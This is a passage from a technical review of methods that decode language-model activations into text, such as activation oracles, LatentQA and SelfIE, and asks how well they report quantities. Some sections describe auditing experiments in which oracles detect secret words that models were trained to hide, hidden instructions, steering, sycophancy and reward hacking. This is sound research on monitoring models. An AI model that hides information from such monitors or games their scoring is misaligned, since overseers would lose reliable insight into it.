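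Two interventions are evidence that the model uses this curve. When the researchers deleted the directions that carry the count, the model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break, and hardly changed elsewhere. In a prompt that ended 42 characters into a line, they also replaced the average activation for that count with the average for other counts. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they altered only the six dimensions the curve occupies.

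The count is not exact. A probe after layer 1 that chose among all 150 values had a root mean squared error of 5 characters, so "about 40" would be a better answer from a decoder at that layer than "42". The character count would also be a good quantity for testing decoders, because a decoder could not copy it from nearby text, and to get it by text inversion would have to reconstruct the whole line and count the characters.

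### Seven days or a continuous ring

Neighbouring values are close together on a curve of 150 character counts, while seven weekdays on a ring are widely spaced. Researchers disagree about whether points in the gaps between weekdays represent anything in the model.

Engels and colleagues saw that the days formed seven clusters with nothing between them. To look for intermediate values, they gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30, the early phrase lay slightly towards Sunday and the late phrase slightly towards Tuesday. They took this as a sign that the ring represents time continuously.

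Later work found that a model's output changes smoothly as its activation moves around the ring. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day is four days after Monday. They averaged the layer-28 activations for each correct answer, drew a smooth curve through the averages, and set the model's activation to 50 points along the curve between two days. The model's probabilities shifted steadily through the days in between. Along a straight line between the same two days, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. They found similar results for months, letters and people's ages. Bhalla and colleagues also reported smooth changes in the same model's output when they moved between the averages for neighbouring values of concepts including days,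 temperatures and colours.

Gupta and colleagues used the same model and the same method of drawing the curve, but moved the activation much earlier, at the weekday's token in layer 2. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and measured the effect at the end of the sentence. The output stayed nearly constant around each day and changed quickly between days. A small movement around the ring had 3.7 times as much effect between days as at a day. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B and only 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. When they moved the activation at layer 28 instead, they too found a smooth response.

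The two results are therefore consistent, and the early-layer test is more informative about what the ring represents. By layer 28 of 32, little computation remains before the output, so a small change in the activation will produce a small change in the probabilities whether or not the points between two days mean anything. A change at layer 2 must pass through the rest of the network. The model's eventual need to choose one of seven names is probably not the only reason for the steps, because the sentences did not call for a weekday as the next word, and a weaker version of the pattern remained when the researchers excluded all weekday names from the output.

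They also looked for activations that naturally fall in the gaps between days. If the ring represented time continuously through the week, an activation for late Monday evening should lie almost halfway to Tuesday, or about 25° from the centre of the Monday cluster. Across 22 clock times, the shift was never more than 6.3°, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" produced similar shifts. The model represents the time of day, but almost entirely outside the plane of the ring. Moving the activation up to halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push in a direction off the ring that separates early from late changed it by one to two hours.

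In sentences that were uncertain about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved towards the centre of the ring but stayed in line with one of the two days, so it did not fill the gaps between days either. When the sentence gave both days equal weight, the activation was 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre than when the sentence was definite.

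In ordinary web text, activations for the same day were widely scattered, which at first appeared to contradict this. The researchers took each excerpt, substituted the other six days in turn, and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, and seven separate clusters appeared, because the surrounding text had mostly shifted all seven days together. When a circular probe is fitted on simple templates and applied to real documents, the same shift can produce estimates "between" two days that have nothing to do with the calendar.

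I think the evidence now favours seven separate states for weekdays, although it comes from three fairly small models. Researchers do not yet fully understand why activations have regions where small changes make little difference.

The result fits the theory of Modell and colleagues, in which a concept with a discrete set of values produces a discrete set of points. The result does not apply to quantities with many closely spaced values, for which the evidence is different.

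In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) fitted a curve to Llama 2 7B's representations of the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books. Adding the vector for a chosen year to the activation at a work's title made the model more likely to give a release date within two years of that year. This worked best around layers 8 and 14, but the results depended heavily on the year chosen. These layers are well before the output, so the objection to late-layer tests applies less here.

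In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long series of random numbers and examined how it represents their mean, which can take any value. They could build a probe for a mean of 350 by interpolating between the probes for 300 and 400, without retraining. Such interpolation would not work between seven unrelated categories. However, they tested moving along the curve at the last layer, so the smooth response there is weaker evidence.

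| Study | Variable | Where the change took place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Weekdays | Layer 2 of 32 | Steps, one for each day |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | Weekdays, months, letters, ages | Layer 28 of 32 | Smooth passage through neighbouring values |
| Modell | Release years, 1950 to 2020 | All layers, best near 8 and 14 | Partial shift towards the chosen year |
| Sarfati and colleagues | Mean of a number series, 300 to 700 | Last layer | Output follows the chosen mean |
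| Gurnee and colleagues | Characters in a line, 1 to 150 | Early layers | Line breaks follow the altered count |

### What a decoder's answer can lose

If a model uses only seven positions on the weekday ring, a decoder that outputs "Monday" captures the position fully. It may still lose the uncertainty, because "Monday" could describe either a definite Monday or a sentence that only suggests Monday. If the decoder outputs "late on Monday", it may well be right, but it is probably combining two separate pieces of information rather than reading a finer position on the ring.

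If a model represents and uses positions between the named values of a quantity, a decoder that answers with a name is rounding. Suppose a model represented the exact date on a yearly loop and a decoder answered "March". If that answer is taken to mean the middle of the month, it could be off by 15 days, and would be off by about a week on average. With seven names spaced evenly around a circle and true positions anywhere on it, a decoder that always chose the nearest name would still have an average error of about 13°. An error of that size would come from the limited set of names, so a researcher should ask the decoder for a date or a number before concluding that it misread the activation.

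As of December 2026, no published test appears to have measured a text decoder's angular error on a circular variable. The studies above used probes and interventions, so any conclusion drawn from them about decoders is an inference.

The hour of the day would be a good variable for a first experiment, because a decoder can name any hour and include minutes. Feucht and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "It is currently 13:00. What time will it be in four hours?", and it answered 97 per cent of them correctly when the interval was at most a day. The question does not contain the correct hour, so the decoder cannot copy it, but it could still recover the question and do the sum itself.

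The researcher would save the activation at the last token in every layer and fit a circular probe with some of the hours held out. At a layer where the probe works on those hours, the next step is to inject the same activations into the decoder and ask for the time on a 24-hour clock. An answer of "5 pm" becomes 17:00, or 255°, and the error formula applies as before. The decoder's average error can then stand beside the probe's on identical activations, and beside the six hours expected from guessing. (Averaging repeated answers needs a circular method too, since the plain average of 23:00 and 01:00 is noon.)

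As with magnitudes, it helps to examine individual errors. On a clock, a cluster of twelve-hour errors would suggest confusion between morning and evening. To test finer positions, the researcher could repeat the experiment with questions whose answers are times such as 17:15 or 17:30. Activations from these questions are preferable to artificial points between two hours, because a decoder may give a fluent answer for an activation that the target model would never produce.

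## Inserting an activation into a decoder

To read a saved activation, a researcher injects it into the decoder at a placeholder token, such as "x" or "?", that has no relevant meaning. Methods differ in which layer they inject it into and whether they first change its length (its norm). Changing the length can remove information about the amount of something, even if the decoder can still identify what is present.

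### Patchscopes

Suppose the researcher wants to read the attendance from "The hall held 112 people" with Patchscopes. As Ghandeharioun and colleagues describe it, the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a source layer and position, such as layer 15 at "people". Run the target model on the sentence and save that activation.
2. Transform the activation if necessary, for example because the decoder is a different model whose vectors have a different number of entries.
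3. Write a prompt for the decoder with a placeholder in it, such as "The number of people in x", and run the decoder up to a chosen layer.
4. Replace the decoder's vector at "x" with the saved activation, run the remaining layers, and let the decoder continue the text.

The replacement in the last step is

r ← f(h)

where h is the target model's activation, r is the decoder's vector at the placeholder and f is the transformation. When a model decodes its own activations, f normally leaves them unchanged. (Ghandeharioun and colleagues use "target model" for the decoder, whereas work on activation oracles uses it for the model under study.)

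The prompt determines what information the decoder extracts from the activation. To find out which token a model was about to predict, the researchers used a prompt that repeats a few unrelated tokens, in the pattern "cat → cat; hello → hello", and ends with the placeholder. From layer 10 upwards, this worked better than existing tools in all four models they tried. A prompt of this kind would be a poor choice for measuring magnitude, because it makes the decoder likely to copy a token. The decoder could correctly output "112" even if the activation contained no representation of the number's size.

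In another experiment, GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, decoded its own activations on the names of countries, companies and other subjects. Without any training for the task, it did significantly better than linear probes on six of twelve kinds of attribute. For example, it named a company's chief executive 47.8 per cent of the time, compared with 5.0 per cent for the probe, and a country's currency 51.0 per cent of the time, compared with 17.7 per cent. But half of the twelve tasks had fewer than 40 examples, so the probes had very little training data.

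The scoring also favoured the decoder. The researchers tried every possible target layer and counted an answer as correct if the right word appeared within 20 tokens for at least one layer. This is a reasonable test of whether an attribute can be recovered at all, but it would be a bad rule for numbers. A decoder that produced a different round number at each of 30 layers would have a good chance of producing "100" at one of them, whatever the activation contained.

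None of the paper's experiments prompted the decoder for a quantity. The closest result is a description that Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, generated from its layer-6 activation for "Diana, Princess of Wales". The description included the dates 1961–1997, which were not in the source prompt. As with the height of the Eiffel Tower, the decoder may have produced the dates from its own knowledge rather than from the activation.

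Ghandeharioun and colleagues also noticed that descriptions became less accurate when they patched activations into later layers, and they suggest that the placeholder may be responsible. If the replacement happens at layer 10, the decoder has already processed the literal "x" through the earlier layers, and tokens generated later can still attend to the vectors from those layers. The first generated token doesn't have this problem when the placeholder comes last in the prompt. In a model with one token per digit, the interference could then affect the second and third digits of "112" but not the first.

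### SelfIE

SelfIE also replaces the vector at a placeholder, but its prompt presents the activation as a message. In Chen and colleagues' standard set-up, the user's turn consists of five placeholders and the reply begins "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". The researchers insert the same activation at all five placeholders at layer 3, and repeat this each time the decoder generates a token. They mostly used Llama 2 70B Chat as both the target model and the decoder.

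Their quantitative test of decoding used TextWorld, which generates text-based games. The target model read a description of several actions and objects, and the decoder had to choose which of two states an object was in at the end. It was right 60 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the source layer, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A linear probe needed about 100 training examples to do as well. The decoder chose between only two states, so the test doesn't show whether it can read graded quantities either.

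A follow-up with smaller models is more useful for anyone planning to ask a decoder for numbers. Llama 2 7B did worse on the test, but 27 per cent of its responses chose neither of the two options, compared with 18 per cent for the 13B model and 4 per cent for the 70B model. When the researchers excluded these responses, all three models had similar accuracy. If a small decoder answers "a large crowd" to a request for a figure, it may simply have ignored the instruction.

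SelfIE also comes with a way to estimate which words in the output depend on the activation. For each generated token, the researchers compute

score = P(token | earlier text, activation inserted) − P(token | earlier text, no activation inserted)

Suppose the output is "Mount Everest is 8,849 metres high". The name should have a high score, because the decoder would be unlikely to produce it without the activation. But once the name is in the text, the decoder can predict the height from its training, so the digits should score close to zero.

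### When the decoder has never seen such a vector

Neither method trains the decoder to read inserted activations. Each layer of a language model has learned to process the vectors that normally reach it, and a layer-15 activation can be very unlike the vectors at layer 3. Chen and colleagues hypothesised that this difference would not matter much, because every layer adds to the same residual stream and the layers might share a representation. Their results give this some support, since insertion worked at many layers. In the 80-layer 70B model, accuracy was generally higher when the activation was inserted below layer 20. They suggest that after a later insertion, too few layers remain to carry the information to the position where the decoder writes its answer.

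Other researchers have found larger problems. Pan and colleagues argue that inserting activations without training the decoder is brittle because activations and token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) have different distributions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw an extreme case when they first built natural language autoencoders. They used a copy of the target model, with no further training, as the verbalizer and inserted activations in place of a token embedding. The output was nonsense, so they had to train the copy on text summaries before the main training. Barez and colleagues likewise treat LatentQA's fine-tuning as a remedy for unfamiliar inputs.

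Zhao and colleagues compared trained and untrained methods under the same protocol. For each text, which was up to 64 tokens long, they took the activation at the last token and asked one question about the gist and one about a detail. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1. The table shows the scores on the detail questions, with each method at its best layer.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-Small-24B |
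|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.036 | 0.012 |
| SelfIE | 0.132 | 0.046 |
| Activation oracle | 0.465 | 0.542 |
| LatentQA | 0.527 | 0.548 |

The untrained methods still answered about 98 per cent of the questions, so most of their failures were wrong answers rather than refusals. The task is harder than naming a country's currency, because one vector has to supply a detail from a whole passage. The trained decoders had also been trained to answer questions, which probably explains part of the gap. Even so, a number that an untrained decoder states fluently deserves very little trust until the decoder has passed a test on known values.

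### Three ways to inject

Patchscopes, SelfIE and LatentQA all use replacement. In LatentQA, Pan and colleagues take activations from layer 15 of the target model and insert them at layer 0 of the decoder.

Karvonen and colleagues began with the same rule for activation oracles but ran into trouble. During training, the decoder's own vectors at the placeholder positions grew enormously before the replacement took place. When the researchers injected after the first layer, the vectors grew about 20-fold, and when they injected after the second, about 100,000-fold. They therefore switched to addition:

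r′ = r + ‖r‖ · h/‖h‖

Dividing h by its length ‖h‖ leaves a vector of length 1 in the same direction. Multiplying by ‖r‖ then gives it the length of r, the decoder's vector at that position. If ‖r‖ is 4, for example, the added vector has length 4 whether the original activation had length 10 or 200. The oracle adds this rescaled vector to r after its second layer.

Natural language autoencoders go back to replacement, but with a rescaled activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replace the placeholder's token embedding e according to

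e ← α · h/‖h‖

where α is a constant, the same for every activation. Karvonen and colleagues used a similar rule for their oracle on Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the name "activation oracle" does not by itself settle which formula applies.

| Method | Injection rule | Place in the decoder | Length of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | r ← f(h) | Any chosen layer | Kept, if f does not change it |
| SelfIE | r ← h | Layer 3, at five placeholders | Kept |
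| LatentQA | r ← h | Layer 0 | Kept |
| Activation oracle, open models | r ← r + ‖r‖ · h/‖h‖ | After the second layer | Discarded |
| Activation oracle, Claude 3.5 Haiku | r ← constant · h/‖h‖ | Layer 0 | Discarded |
| Natural language autoencoder | e ← α · h/‖h‖ | Token embedding | Discarded |

Rescaling has practical advantages. Karvonen and colleagues wanted one decoder to accept activations from different layers, and differences between two activations, without adjusting the strength for each. Activation lengths can also vary a great deal within one layer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B occasionally produces activations far longer than the rest.

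### What a quantity loses when the length goes

The last three rules in the table produce exactly the same decoder input for h and 2h, so no amount of training can teach the decoder to distinguish activations that differ only in length. These rules do preserve any information carried by direction. Points on the weekday ring or on the curve of character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku should be well preserved, because the vectors for different values point in different directions.

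Many quantities probably affect both. The following example is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose the activation for a letter of complaint consists of a base vector of length 10, which represents the topic, the language and so on, plus a vector of length a for the writer's anger. The anger vector is at right angles to the base. By Pythagoras, the combined vector has length √(100 + a²), and its angle from the base is

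θ = arctan(a/10)

Rescaling sets the length to a fixed value, and only the angle remains.

| Strength of anger, a | Length before rescaling | Angle from the base |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 6° |
| 5 | 11.2 | 27° |
| 50 | 51.0 | 79° |
| 100 | 100.5 | 84° |

Increasing the anger strength from 1 to 5 turns the vector by about 21°, but increasing it from 50 to 100 turns it by less than 6°. A linear probe that reads the original activation along the anger direction would still return 50 and 100.

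High strengths still produce different angles, so a decoder that could measure the angle perfectly, and knew the length of the base, could still calculate a. In practice, small errors would matter far more at high strengths. An error of one degree either way gives an estimate between 4.8 and 5.2 at strength 5, and between about 85 and 121 at strength 100.

The angle also depends on the length of the base vector. If a second letter has a base vector of length 20 and anger of strength 5, the angle is 14°, the same as for anger of strength 2.5 on a base of length 10. After rescaling, the decoder receives only the strength of the anger relative to the rest of the activation. It could therefore rank two equally angry letters differently because one deals with a more complicated subject and so has a longer base vector.

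The effect of this compression on real activations depends on how strong such concepts usually are. When a is well below the length of the base, the angle rises almost in proportion to a, so mild intensities remain distinguishable. The compression would be most serious for very strong concepts, including any that a researcher has amplified.

Plain replacement avoids the initial loss, but the decoder still cannot make full use of the length. Most current transformers rescale a copy of the residual stream before each attention module or MLP, so the first module after the injection receives the same input for h and 2h. The length still has an indirect effect, because later layers add their outputs to the unscaled vector, and the same addition changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. The target model has the same limitation, so a quantity stored purely in the length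 would be hard for that model to use.

Before running the decoder, a researcher can test whether rescaling removes information about the quantity by fitting one probe on the original activations and another on h/‖h‖. If the second probe does much worse, some of that information is in the activation's length, and a decoder that rescales its input loses it. If both probes do equally well, rescaling is unlikely to explain a poor answer. The second probe is also the fairer comparison for an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder, because it has the same information as the decoder.

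### Layer, positions and strength

The accuracy of an oracle can depend heavily on which layer the activation comes from. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested oracles on models that had learned to hint at a secret word without writing it. Their oracle for Qwen3.6-27B named the word 6 per cent of the time from activations at half depth and 41 per cent at three-quarters depth, although it had been trained on activations from both depths.

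The best depth also varied between models. Of the three depths used in training, Torrielli and colleagues got the highest accuracy at three-quarters for Gemma-3-27B, but at one-quarter for Gemma-2-9B. Karvonen and colleagues got better results at half depth than at three-quarters on all three of their hidden-information tasks. On simple yes-or-no classification, their oracles worked about equally well from a quarter to three-quarters of the way through the network, and much worse in the first tenth.

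All of these tests concerned categories. For a quantity, the probe is a better starting point because it shows at which layers the value is available. The researcher then needs to choose one of those layers that also suits the decoder. For example, the usual three training depths for an oracle correspond to layers 8, 16 and 24 in Llama 3.1 8B. The probe needed layers 22 to 25 for the calendar questions of Feucht and colleagues, so only layer 24 would give the oracle much chance of recovering the answer.

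Telling the decoder which layer an activation came from appears to matter less. Activation oracles receive the layer number in their prompt, but *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that omitting it made little difference when decoders predicted the results of patching experiments. The decoder could usually infer the layer from the activation and the rest of the input.

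An oracle can receive activations from one token or from a whole passage, with one placeholder per activation. SelfIE's five placeholders, by contrast, all hold the same activation. Karvonen and colleagues found that the whole sequence worked better on most of their tasks. The exception was the secret-word task, where one well-chosen token worked noticeably better. On a task about the user's gender, using the last ten tokens raised accuracy from 97.0 to 99.5 per cent. They generally recommend using the whole sequence when there are no known answers to compare the options against.

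That advice suits an audit for hidden behaviour better than a test of numerical reading. A decoder given the whole sequence also receives the activations at "112" and can recover the numeral by text inversion. Karvonen and colleagues used more single-token examples in their classification training data because whole sequences made many of the tasks solvable in this way. In the hall example, giving the decoder only the activation at "people" is a stricter test, but it does not rule out text inversion, because the attention modules may have copied the digits forward.

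The remaining setting is injection strength. Torrielli and colleagues add it to the oracle rule as a factor s multiplying ‖r‖, with a default of 1. The corresponding setting in a natural language autoencoder is α, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend setting near the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the source layer, much longer than a typical token embedding. They suspect that a long vector passes through the decoder's early layers with little change and reaches the layers that can interpret it. The verbalizer was sensitive to α, and in informal tests it did slightly better when it could learn its own linear adjustment of the activation instead.

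An experiment on quantities should use the same injection strength, layer and positions for every activation. If researchers raise the strength whenever the decoder gives a vague answer, some values may get stronger injections than others, and any trend in the answers could then come from the difference in strength. It is safer to choose all three settings using values that are not in the test, as with a probe's layer.

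## Asking a trained decoder for a quantity

LatentQA and activation oracles fine-tune a decoder to answer questions about the vectors it receives. Whether the decoder can report a price or an age depends partly on how often its training included questions about such quantities.

### How LatentQA makes its training data

Pan and colleagues build each example from an instruction, which they call the control, and an ordinary user message, the stimulus. The control might tell the assistant to talk like a pirate, and the stimulus might ask what to cook for dinner. The target model processes both, and the researchers save its activations. OpenAI's o1 model supplied the questions and answers, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate". Each of the 16,732 training examples consists of activations, a question and an answer. Some examples leave out the activations at the control's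 tokens, so the decoder has to infer the instruction from its effect on the activations at later tokens.

During fine-tuning, the decoder receives the activations h and the question q and learns to predict the answer one token at a time. The loss is

L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, q, h)

where yₜ is the t-th token of the answer. This is the cross-entropy loss, which gives no credit for a number that is nearly right.

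This loss can still teach the decoder approximate values over many examples. If similar activations occur equally often with 108, 112 and 117, the decoder minimises its average loss by splitting its probability equally among the three. But it needs many examples with values near these, unless its earlier training as a language model already taught it that 112 and 113 are close together.

Pan and colleagues evaluated their decoder on hidden personas and on facts that link a subject to an attribute, but they did not ask it for a quantity in either evaluation.

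Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues argue in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) that the LatentQA data probably encourage vague answers. Many of the questions are about details of a complicated prompt that may be hard to recover from the activations. When the information is missing, training rewards the decoder for guessing well. For example, if the vector doesn't contain the size of a crowd, "a large crowd" is a safer guess than any specific number.

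They replaced the data with questions about a model's own reasoning. Another model splits a written chain of reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be plausibly answerable from the first part's activations but hard to answer from its text. This change alone raised the average score on their benchmark, AObench, from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. The answers became more specific, but at first they also contained more invented details.

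### What an activation oracle learns to output

Karvonen and colleagues combined the LatentQA data with two other tasks. Only one of the three regularly asks for exact strings.

| Training task | Example question | Correct answer | When an exact number matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-prompt questions | What is the assistant's tone? | Formal and professional | Only if the question is about a number in the prompt |
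| Classification | Is this sentiment positive? | Yes | Never in the answer itself |
| Context prediction | Can you predict the previous 8 tokens? | The tokens themselves | Whenever a numeral is among the tokens |

The first two tasks supply about 400,000 examples and context prediction about 600,000. For context prediction, the researchers take between 1 and 20 consecutive activations and ask the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens immediately before or after them. These tokens never overlap with the ones the activations came from, so the oracle can't just decode each activation into its own token.

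If the text reads "The hall held 112 people" and the oracle receives the activation at "people", context prediction rewards the oracle for outputting "112". An oracle can do well at this by recovering a string of characters, which is text inversion. The three tasks do not regularly require the oracle to report a magnitude that the text does not state, such as the number of characters in a line or the total of an invoice before the model writes it.

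The main results concern hidden words, traits and topics. On models that hint at a secret word without saying it, the oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. It identified a hidden instruction encoded in the prompt 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier method. Across four auditing tasks, the best oracles matched or beat every earlier method that uses a model's internals. On three of the tasks, they also matched or beat the methods that only prompt the model.

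Another test used models that had learned invented biographies. The prompt contained only a person's name, and the oracle had to report an attribute such as a favourite food. In the open models, accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without training to about 14 per cent with the full mixture. It reached 35 per cent in Claude 3.5 Haiku. All six attributes were categories, and answers were either right or wrong, so these scores don't measure how far off an oracle would be on a quantity such as a birth year.

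Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often produce wrong guesses and are not trained to express uncertainty. This is a particular problem for numbers, because an answer of "45" looks the same whether the oracle guessed it or read it from the activations.

Later comparisons of training data have also focused on detection. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares two training mixtures on five tasks, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The new mixture raised the score for detecting reward hacking from 0.808 to 0.950, where 0.5 is chance, but did worse on the other four tasks. The choice of training data therefore affects which properties an oracle can report, but these scores do not measure how accurately it reports an amount.

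### Predicting the answer to a sum

In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli and colleagues (2026) tested the publicly released Qwen3 oracles on numbers. They gave Qwen3 32B arithmetic problems and closed its reasoning section in advance, so it had to answer without writing out any steps. Before the model began its answer, they took activations from layer 32 of 64 and asked the oracle to predict the result.

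The oracle received activations from the whole prompt in one condition and from only the formatting tokens that open the assistant's turn in the other. These tokens come after the problem and are the same for every problem, so any information about the sum in their activations has to come from the model's processing.

The oracle repeated the same few numbers, including "10" and "12", for every problem, even when the answer was −8369 or 138.

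The oracle clearly failed as a tool here, but it is less clear what the activations contained. The model may not have worked out the answer by layer 32, halfway through the network. In the calendar questions of Feucht and colleagues, the final answer became readable only well past the halfway point, although plain arithmetic may finish earlier. A probe for the result, fitted to the same activations from Qwen3 32B, would show whether they contained it.

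Qwen models write one digit at a time, so before the answer begins, the model needs only the minus sign of −8369 or the "1" of 138. It could work out the remaining digits as it writes. An activation from before the answer might therefore hold the number's sign and rough size but not all its digits. Piskorz and colleagues were able to read the sign and rough size at that stage in number series.

A fairer test would ask separately for the sign, the number of digits and the first digit. It would also compare the oracle's answer with the number the model then writes, because a model that answers wrongly may never have represented the correct result.

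Even by this looser standard, the oracle did badly. "10" has the wrong sign for −8369 and half as many digits. In the whole-prompt condition, the activations at the numerals must have carried the numbers in the problem, and an oracle that could recover them might have computed the answer itself. The answer's absence from the activations therefore would not fully explain the failure in that condition.

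Jakkli and colleagues caution that the oracle may have had a constant bias towards certain numbers, with the correct number high on its list of possible outputs but never at the top. They did not test this rigorously.

Bauer and colleagues found a bias of this kind in yes-or-no questions. When they asked an oracle whether a model's reasoning was sycophantic, it tended to answer "No" and was right only 50 per cent of the time. But the oracle's probabilities distinguished the cases better than its answers did. In a random pair of one sycophantic and one ordinary case, it gave "Yes" a higher score relative to "No" for the sycophantic case about 83 per cent of the time.

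A similar check for arithmetic would compare the probability the oracle assigns to "138" when it receives activations from the problem whose answer is 138 and when it receives activations from other problems. If the probability is consistently higher with the right activations, the oracle is getting some information about the answer from them, even though it repeatedly outputs "10".

An oracle can give a wrong number for at least three reasons: the activation lacked the value, the oracle could not extract it, or the oracle extracted something but a stronger tendency determined the output. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) uses the term "AO-verbalizability" for an oracle's ability to turn information in an activation into the intended answer. This term separates the first reason from the other two.

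### Detecting a steering vector

The same study reports a more encouraging result for an intensity. Jakkli and colleagues steered a model towards talking like a pirate by adding c · v to its activations, where v is a vector for pirate talk and the coefficient c ranged from 0 to 1. At each value of c, they asked the oracle five questions, including whether the model was behaving strangely and what it was thinking about.

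At a steering coefficient of 0.15, the model's text was nearly identical to the unsteered version. The oracle detected the shift, but a language model given only the text did not. By 0.5, the text had changed completely. At 1.0, the model produced only a string of fours, and the oracle returned empty answers.

The result at 0.15 shows that an oracle can detect a change in an activation that is too small to affect the text, but not that it could tell 0.15 from 0.30. The empty answers at 1.0 also suggest that the amount of pirate talk in the oracle's output is not a reliable measure of steering strength, since the strongest steering would get the lowest reading.

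The choice of concept probably helped. Pirate personas are a standard example in the LatentQA data, so the oracle had been trained to recognise them. Jakkli and colleagues describe detecting steering as closer to the oracle's training than the tasks it failed.

Steering would still be a good basis for a proper test of intensity, because the researcher sets the coefficient c and so knows the right answer. The researcher could ask the oracle to rate a concept's strength from 0 to 10 at each value of c and check whether the ratings increase with c. The test should include concepts from outside the training data, and random vectors of the same length as a control.

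The oracle's injection rule compresses differences between strong intensities, so the oracle is more likely to distinguish an intensity of 0.1 from 0.2 than to distinguish two very strong intensities.

### Labels, facts and the size of the decoder

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) introduces a trained decoder (UAV) that can read activations from a different model. A small network, the adapter, converts each activation into 64 vectors that the decoder can process like token embeddings. The adapter first learns to help the decoder reconstruct the original text. Then the adapter and weights added to the decoder are trained together on about 950,000 question-and-answer examples.

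The researchers took layer-27 activations from Llama 3.1 8B and tried Qwen3 decoders with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters. Performance on classification questions was fairly stable across sizes. Size mattered more for questions about specific facts. The largest decoder generally did best on these, but performance did not improve steadily with size, and the 8-billion-parameter decoder was often no better than the 4-billion one. A small decoder may therefore be adequate for finding out whether an invoice is overdue but unreliable for judging whether the activation contains the total.

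Part of the stability on classification has little to do with reading activations. When the researchers removed the adapter's output but kept the fine-tuned decoder, the decoder still answered classification questions much better than the original model did, because it had learned what such answers usually look like. It remained weak on facts, which vary too much from one text to the next to guess without the activations.

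Two judge models also rated 50 answers to factual questions. They found 64 to 70 per cent of the answers at least partly right about the topic, but only 24 to 30 per cent at least partly right about the detail. The questions cover dates and founding years as well as names and places, and the paper does not score the numerical ones separately. A quantity is usually a detail, so the lower figures are the better guide to how well the decoder reports quantities.

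### Reading a patient's age

Zhao and colleagues, who found that trained decoders far outperformed untrained ones, also tested the trained decoders on a graded quantity, patient age. They used 250 one-sentence summaries of clinical notes, each giving a patient's name, age, sex and main complaint. The decoders had to answer "How old is the patient?" from the activation at the last token of each sentence. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it was within two years of the true age.

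The comparison includes the paper's own method, AVPO. Its decoder first reconstructs the text from the activation without access to any question, and a separate model then answers questions from the reconstruction. The table gives the share of correct answers for age and, as an example of a category, sex.

| Method | Age | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the patient | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| UAV | 0.32 | 1.00 |
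| Activation oracle | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| LatentQA | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| AVPO, reconstruction training only | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| AVPO, after four rounds of preference training | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| Original text | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The activation oracle recovered a patient's sex almost perfectly, but on age it closed only about 16 per cent of the gap between the score with no information and the score with the original text. LatentQA closed about 24 per cent. This is the clearest direct evidence that a trained decoder can read a category well and a quantity badly from the same activation.

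However, the test has few distinct ages. Its 250 sentences come from ten fictitious patients, 25 for each, so one patient accounts for a tenth of the score, which is more than the gap between the oracle and LatentQA. Sex is also easier to guess than age, and showing how much of the shortfall comes from the activation would require a probe for age.

Zhao and colleagues print the answers for three of the summaries, and the answers contain more information than the scores. The last two columns show AVPO before and after preference training.

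| True age | UAV | Activation oracle | LatentQA | AVPO before | AVPO after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 17 | 35 | 35 | 17 | 16 |
| 44 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 67 | 72 | 45 | 55 | 65 | 65 |

LatentQA put the three patients in the right order, but its answers spanned only 20 years while the true ages spanned 50. Under the two-year rule, it got one of three right, the same as the oracle, which gave the 44-year-old and the 67-year-old the same age. For the 67-year-old, UAV's answer of 72 and the oracle's answer of 45 both count as wrong, although UAV was off by 5 years and the oracle by 22. A score based on distance from the true age would have reflected these differences.

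Eleven of the fifteen answers end in 5, but none of the true ages do. The decoders may have read a rough age and rounded it, or given ages common in medical text. Three patients are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

The best result on age came from AVPO before preference training, when it had been trained only to reconstruct the text. So text inversion did better than training on questions for a number written in the sentence, but it would be less useful for a quantity the text does not state.

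### Training data for quantities

AVPO's preference training comes closest, among these methods, to training on numerical targets. The decoder writes eight reconstructions of each text, and the researchers score them with

R = 0.35G + 0.35D + 0.30A

where G measures how well a reconstruction preserves the gist, D measures how well it preserves a detail, and A measures the overlap of proper nouns and numbers. The decoder then learns to prefer a high-scoring reconstruction over a low-scoring one.

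The overlap requires exact matches. If the source contains "Alvarez" and "67", a reconstruction containing "Alvarez" and either "65" or "12" gets an A of 0.5. The age test would accept 65 but reject 12.

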